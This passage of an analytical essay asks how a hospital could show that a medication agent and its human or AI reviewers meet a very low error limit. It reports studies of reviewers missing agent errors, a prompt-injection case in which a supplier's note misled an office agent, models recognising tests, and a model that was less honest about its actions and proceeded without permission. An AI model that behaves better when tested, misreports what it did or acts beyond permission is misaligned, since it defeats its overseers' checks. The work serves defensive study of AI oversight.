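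Testing the agent by using it also puts patients at risk. If its true error rate were 10⁻⁴, the 1,000 hospitals would on average have their first catastrophic error within four days. They could avoid this by recording what the agent proposes while staff make the real decisions. Testers can also assemble critical cases from old records or simulations, which reduces the number of cases they need from 300 million to 300,000. But those cases have to resemble future ones, and a recorded proposal doesn't show whether a busy reviewer would have approved it.

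Someone also has to judge whether each decision was right. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers labelled 125 agent actions by risk and agreed only moderately, scoring 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is complete agreement. A drug dose has a clearer right answer than a question about risk, but if two pharmacists disagreed about one case in 1,000, a test of 300,000 cases would contain 300 disputed ones, while an agent exactly at the limit would make only three errors.

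### Combining the agent with a reviewer

Aircraft engineers reach very low failure probabilities by combining parts that fail independently, and the hospital could try the same with its agent and reviewer. Suppose the agent's proposal is wrong in 1% of critical decisions and the reviewer misses one error in 1,000. If the two kinds of failure are independent, the combined error rate is 10⁻² × 10⁻³ = 10⁻⁵, which just meets the limit.

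Each of these rates seems much easier to test than the combined rate. Ten errors in 2,000 proposals would support an upper limit of about 0.85% on the agent's error rate. The hospital could test the reviewer by planting 3,000 errors among the requests and checking whether the reviewer catches them all.

The multiplication no longer works if no reviewer could detect some of the errors. For example, the agent and the reviewer may both rely on a record that gives the wrong weight for the patient. Suppose that 1% of the agent's errors are like this. The reviewer misses all of them and 0.1% of the rest, so the combined error rate is:

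10⁻² × (0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 1.1 × 10⁻⁴

This is 11 times the limit. A reviewer ten times better at catching the other errors would lower this figure only to about 1.0 × 10⁻⁴.

Planted errors are unlikely to reveal this problem, because test designers plant errors that they know how to recognise. The hospital would have to test the reviewer on the agent's own errors. To show that the reviewer misses at most one in 1,000, the reviewer would have to catch all of 3,000 such errors. An agent that is wrong 1% of the time makes 3,000 errors in 300,000 critical decisions, so this test is as long as the direct one. Including errors on less severe decisions could shorten the test, but only if reviewers are as good at catching those as they are at catching errors on critical decisions.

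A second AI model would be cheaper than a human reviewer, but it may miss the same harms as the agent. *SEAM* (2026) tested for this overlap in agents that operate software through its screens. It gave the agents harmful tasks, and separately showed the same model the same view and asked whether to proceed. In the most cautious of five configurations, the agent carried out 9 of the 12 harmful tasks that the model would have allowed as a reviewer, but only 69 of the 433 that it would have stopped.

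A reviewer of this kind would still have prevented most of the harm, letting through only 9 of the 78 harmful actions. If the agent's errors had been independent of the reviewer's, it would have let through only about two. In the other four configurations, agents acted on 84% to 95% of the harmful tasks the reviewer would have allowed and on 40% to 68% of those it would have stopped.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes layers of protection, including training, monitoring and restricted computer environments, so that if one layer fails, others can prevent or limit the harm. This design is sensible, but multiplying the layers' failure rates to estimate how often they all fail requires evidence that they fail on different cases.

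The hospital could make its reviewer's errors more independent of the agent's by asking a pharmacist to work out each dose before seeing the agent's proposal. Simple software would then compare the two doses. The pharmacist could no longer accept a wrong dose just because it looked plausible, but the pharmacist and the agent could still both use the wrong weight unless someone weighed the patient again.

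### How often people miss errors

Recent studies of people overseeing agents have found miss rates far above one in 1,000. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or deny 12 requests each from an office agent. Half of the requests would have broken the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user allowed the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note misled the agent into putting raw invoice data in a file, which it then asked to send to the auditor.

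The volunteers approved 55.0% of unsafe requests when an ordinary prompt briefly described the next action. They approved 24.2% when the interface quoted the user's restriction and linked the request to the earlier steps that led to it. With the second interface, they also approved fewer harmless requests (85.8% instead of 91.7%) and took longer to decide (a median of 33 seconds instead of 16).

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. A plain chronological log of the same facts led to an unsafe approval rate of 32.5%, and the study was too small to establish that the linked display was better than the log. Even at the linked display's rate of 24.2%, an agent that is wrong 1% of the time would cause harm in 2.4 × 10⁻³ of critical decisions, about 240 times the limit.

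These volunteers were unpaid and had nothing at stake, so trained hospital staff might do better. But hospital staff would see long runs of harmless requests between the dangerous ones, whereas on average half the requests in the study were unsafe.

Programmers missed even more in *Looks Fine to Me*, a laboratory study by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026). Each of the 36 participants completed six small programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks did not catch. Participants missed 43 of the 71 defects for which the researchers had results, even though they had been told that the checks covered only basic functions. In 34 of those 43 cases, they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5, so a hospital could not find the missed errors by asking reviewers how sure they were.

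The share of defects that participants caught ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. This variation reduces the benefit of a second reviewer. Suppose that each reviewer catches 8% of the errors in one half of the work and 75% in the other, and that both halves contain the same number of errors. One reviewer then misses 58.5% of errors on average. If the two reviewers' misses were independent, both would miss 34% of errors, but in this case both miss about 45%, because they tend to miss the same ones.

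Attention also seemed to fade quickly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before. When the agent had done one task correctly in between, they caught only 1 of 11. The samples are small, but the results suggest that a hospital could not keep reviewers alert for long by showing them an occasional obvious error.

Better displays may not make people more accurate when they check an agent's work. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports three studies in which people checked records of an agent's steps. Participants missed small errors with large effects. A new display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but had no meaningful effect on their accuracy.

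Surveys suggest that many people look less closely in everyday work. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that 64% of 203 developers often approved at least one type of agent action without close review. The figure was 61% among those who carefully reviewed the code their agents wrote, so careful code reviewers were not much more careful about approving actions. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), 47.7% of software practitioners believed they read permission requests carefully, and 20.6% approved them by default.

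*Let the Agent Do It?* also cites a report that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. To measure how careless these users are, researchers have to know which requests were harmful, because even a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of requests if 99% were harmless.

The number of requests matters too. *Oversight Has a Capacity* argues that a system that sends a reviewer 500 actions a day can be less safe than one that sends five, because each request uses up attention and encourages routine approval. If the agent mistakenly flagged 2% of ordinary decisions, the hospital's reviewers would face about 57 requests a day. The hospital would therefore learn little about its reviewers' usual miss rate from a test in which rested reviewers handled ten requests.

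### When test cases differ from real use

Aircraft engineers can assume that a part will do much the same job in service as in testing, but an agent's job can change whenever someone gives it a new tool or a new kind of request. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) points out that developers build agents to handle tasks without step-by-step instructions, so nobody can list every sequence of actions in advance. It adds that testing these sequences broadly costs more than most organisations can afford.

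OpenAI met this problem with a model trained for long tasks. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), limited use inside the company revealed new kinds of failure that its earlier tests had missed. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from those failures, and restored limited access with more monitoring. A hospital can reduce the problem by giving its agent a short list of permitted tasks, having it hand over everything else, and testing the agent on each new task before adding it to the list.

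Aircraft safety assessment also relies on a fixed design and is repeated when the manufacturer changes that design. AI companies may replace a model several times a year, and the new model can be worse at something a deference policy relies on. *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes a *Wall Street Journal* interview with OpenAI's head of safety systems about GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done, and would go ahead with tasks without asking the user's permission. OpenAI did not release it.

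The hospital should therefore keep using the version it tested until it has tested the next one. If it adopted a new version every six months, it would see only about 500 critical decisions from each. If none went wrong, that would support an upper limit of about 6 × 10⁻³ on the failure probability. Results from the old version would apply to the new one only to the extent that the two were similar.

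Attackers violate another assumption, that dangerous conditions arise by chance, because they can repeat any request that makes the agent fail. Security specialists can search for such requests before release, but if they find none, that mainly shows that finding one would take more effort than they spent. The hospital can limit the damage by using conventional software to block any changes to medication records beyond the first few each hour.

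A valve also works the same way on a test bench as in flight, whereas an AI model may recognise a test and behave better than usual. Suppose the agent recognises 90% of test cases and never makes an error on those. Then only 30,000 of 300,000 error-free cases are evidence about its normal behaviour, and they support a limit of 10⁻⁴ instead of 10⁻⁵. If it recognised every test, the results would not support any limit.

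In its training guidelines, OpenAI asks developers to track whether models recognise tests and to set thresholds that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. Testers can also build more realistic cases from real records and mix unannounced checks into ordinary work. These measures don't fully restore the assumption, because a model might recognise a test without showing it.

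### Safeguards that stop working unnoticed

A policy that passed its tests can still fail later if one of its safeguards breaks without anyone noticing. Aviation engineers call this a latent failure, and its danger depends on the exposure time, the period between one confirmation that the safeguard works and the next. Several parts of a deference policy can fail this way, including the classifier that assigns severity and the channel that carries requests to the reviewer.

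Suppose that the channel fails silently about once every two years, and that the agent treats the lack of an answer as approval. If engineers check the channel once a month, each failure goes unnoticed for about 15 days on average, so the channel is down about 2% of the time. If the agent is wrong in 1% of critical decisions, these outages alone produce an error rate of 0.02 × 0.01 = 2 × 10⁻⁴, or 20 times the limit. Daily checks would reduce it to about 7 × 10⁻⁶, leaving less than a third of the limit for the reviewer's own mistakes.

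Making the agent wait for explicit approval is safer. If the channel breaks, the work stops, which can do harm in urgent cases, but someone soon notices.

This design does not protect against a broken severity classifier. If the classifier starts labelling critical decisions as minor, the agent carries them out without asking, and the reviewer sees only fewer requests. Engineers can send the classifier known critical cases every day and stop the agent if it misses one. These cases should go through the whole system to the reviewer, because testing the classifier alone would not reveal a broken connection between the classifier and the reviewer. If some cases contain planted errors, they also show whether the reviewer has begun to approve everything.

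Random checks can find problems that the known cases do not cover. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists tests of the company's monitors on recorded incidents. The company also rechecks a random 5% of the activity that passes its first screen, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. At the hospital, a 5% sample would contain about one critical decision a week, enough to reveal a complete breakdown of the classifier fairly soon. But if the classifier missed only one kind of critical decision, which arose ten times a year, the sample would include one about every two years on average.

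### Whether numerical targets help

Since no one can measure much of this, some developers may prefer to argue for an agent's safety without a numerical target. They could use a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) describe in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes safety cases as one way developers of the most capable models can explain why their systems are safe enough. A safety case can include probabilities, but it can also rest on design features, test results and expert judgment.

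OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, says that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says that making them as rigorous as in aviation or nuclear power is difficult because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. The Indian Express notes that the guidelines cover training and not deployment, so a hospital could not use them as evidence for its own policy. In November, OpenAI said it had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and again before public release.

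The objection to numerical targets is that they give a false impression of precision. Multiplying an estimated agent error rate by an estimated reviewer miss rate may give 10⁻⁵, but a small, overlooked tendency for both to fail on the same actions can make the true rate ten times higher. A manager who sees only the result may stop looking for these shared failures. The result also depends on which actions the experts count as errors, and they may disagree.

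A written argument can draw attention to dangers for which there is no failure rate. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case* (Bowman, 2025) describes Anthropic's analysis of whether its model Claude Opus 4 could sabotage people's work. Over six months, the team gathered information from hundreds of people and wrote a 60-page report on nine representative pathways to catastrophic harm. Studying real deployments exposed constraints that hypothetical exercises had missed.

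But a written argument can also be incomplete. thezvi considers OpenAI's list of safeguards a great improvement on current practice, but worries that it relies on listing risks and doubts that the whole list would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. Fault trees also rely on listing risks, and leaving out the probabilities does not remove that weakness.

The main argument for numerical targets is that they show how much evidence is missing. Suppose a supplier reports 3,000 critical decisions without an error. This record supports only a limit of 10⁻³, for that version of the agent on those tasks. A limit of 10⁻⁵ would require a hundred times as much evidence, so the hospital has a clear reason not to let the agent act alone. Without a numerical target, the same record might look like strong support in a written safety case.

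Both arguments are sound because they concern different uses of the number. The objection applies to a developer who presents 10⁻⁵ as the agent's known error rate. It is much weaker against a hospital that uses 10⁻⁵ as a requirement and separately reports the upper limit on the error rate that its tests support. For minor and major actions, where the hospital's limits are 10% and 1%, tests can show whether the agent meets them. For critical actions, tests are more likely to reveal that the agent falls short than to confirm that it meets the limit.

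A lack of evidence about the agent does not by itself justify sending every critical decision to a reviewer, because the hospital also needs evidence about the reviewer. If reviewers miss errors as often as they did in the studies, their approval would leave the error rate far above 10⁻⁵. For medication records, the hospital would do better to have pharmacists work out and enter the changes themselves. The hospital could test a looser limit of 10⁻³ within three years, but at 1,000 critical decisions a year, that limit would allow about one catastrophic error a year.
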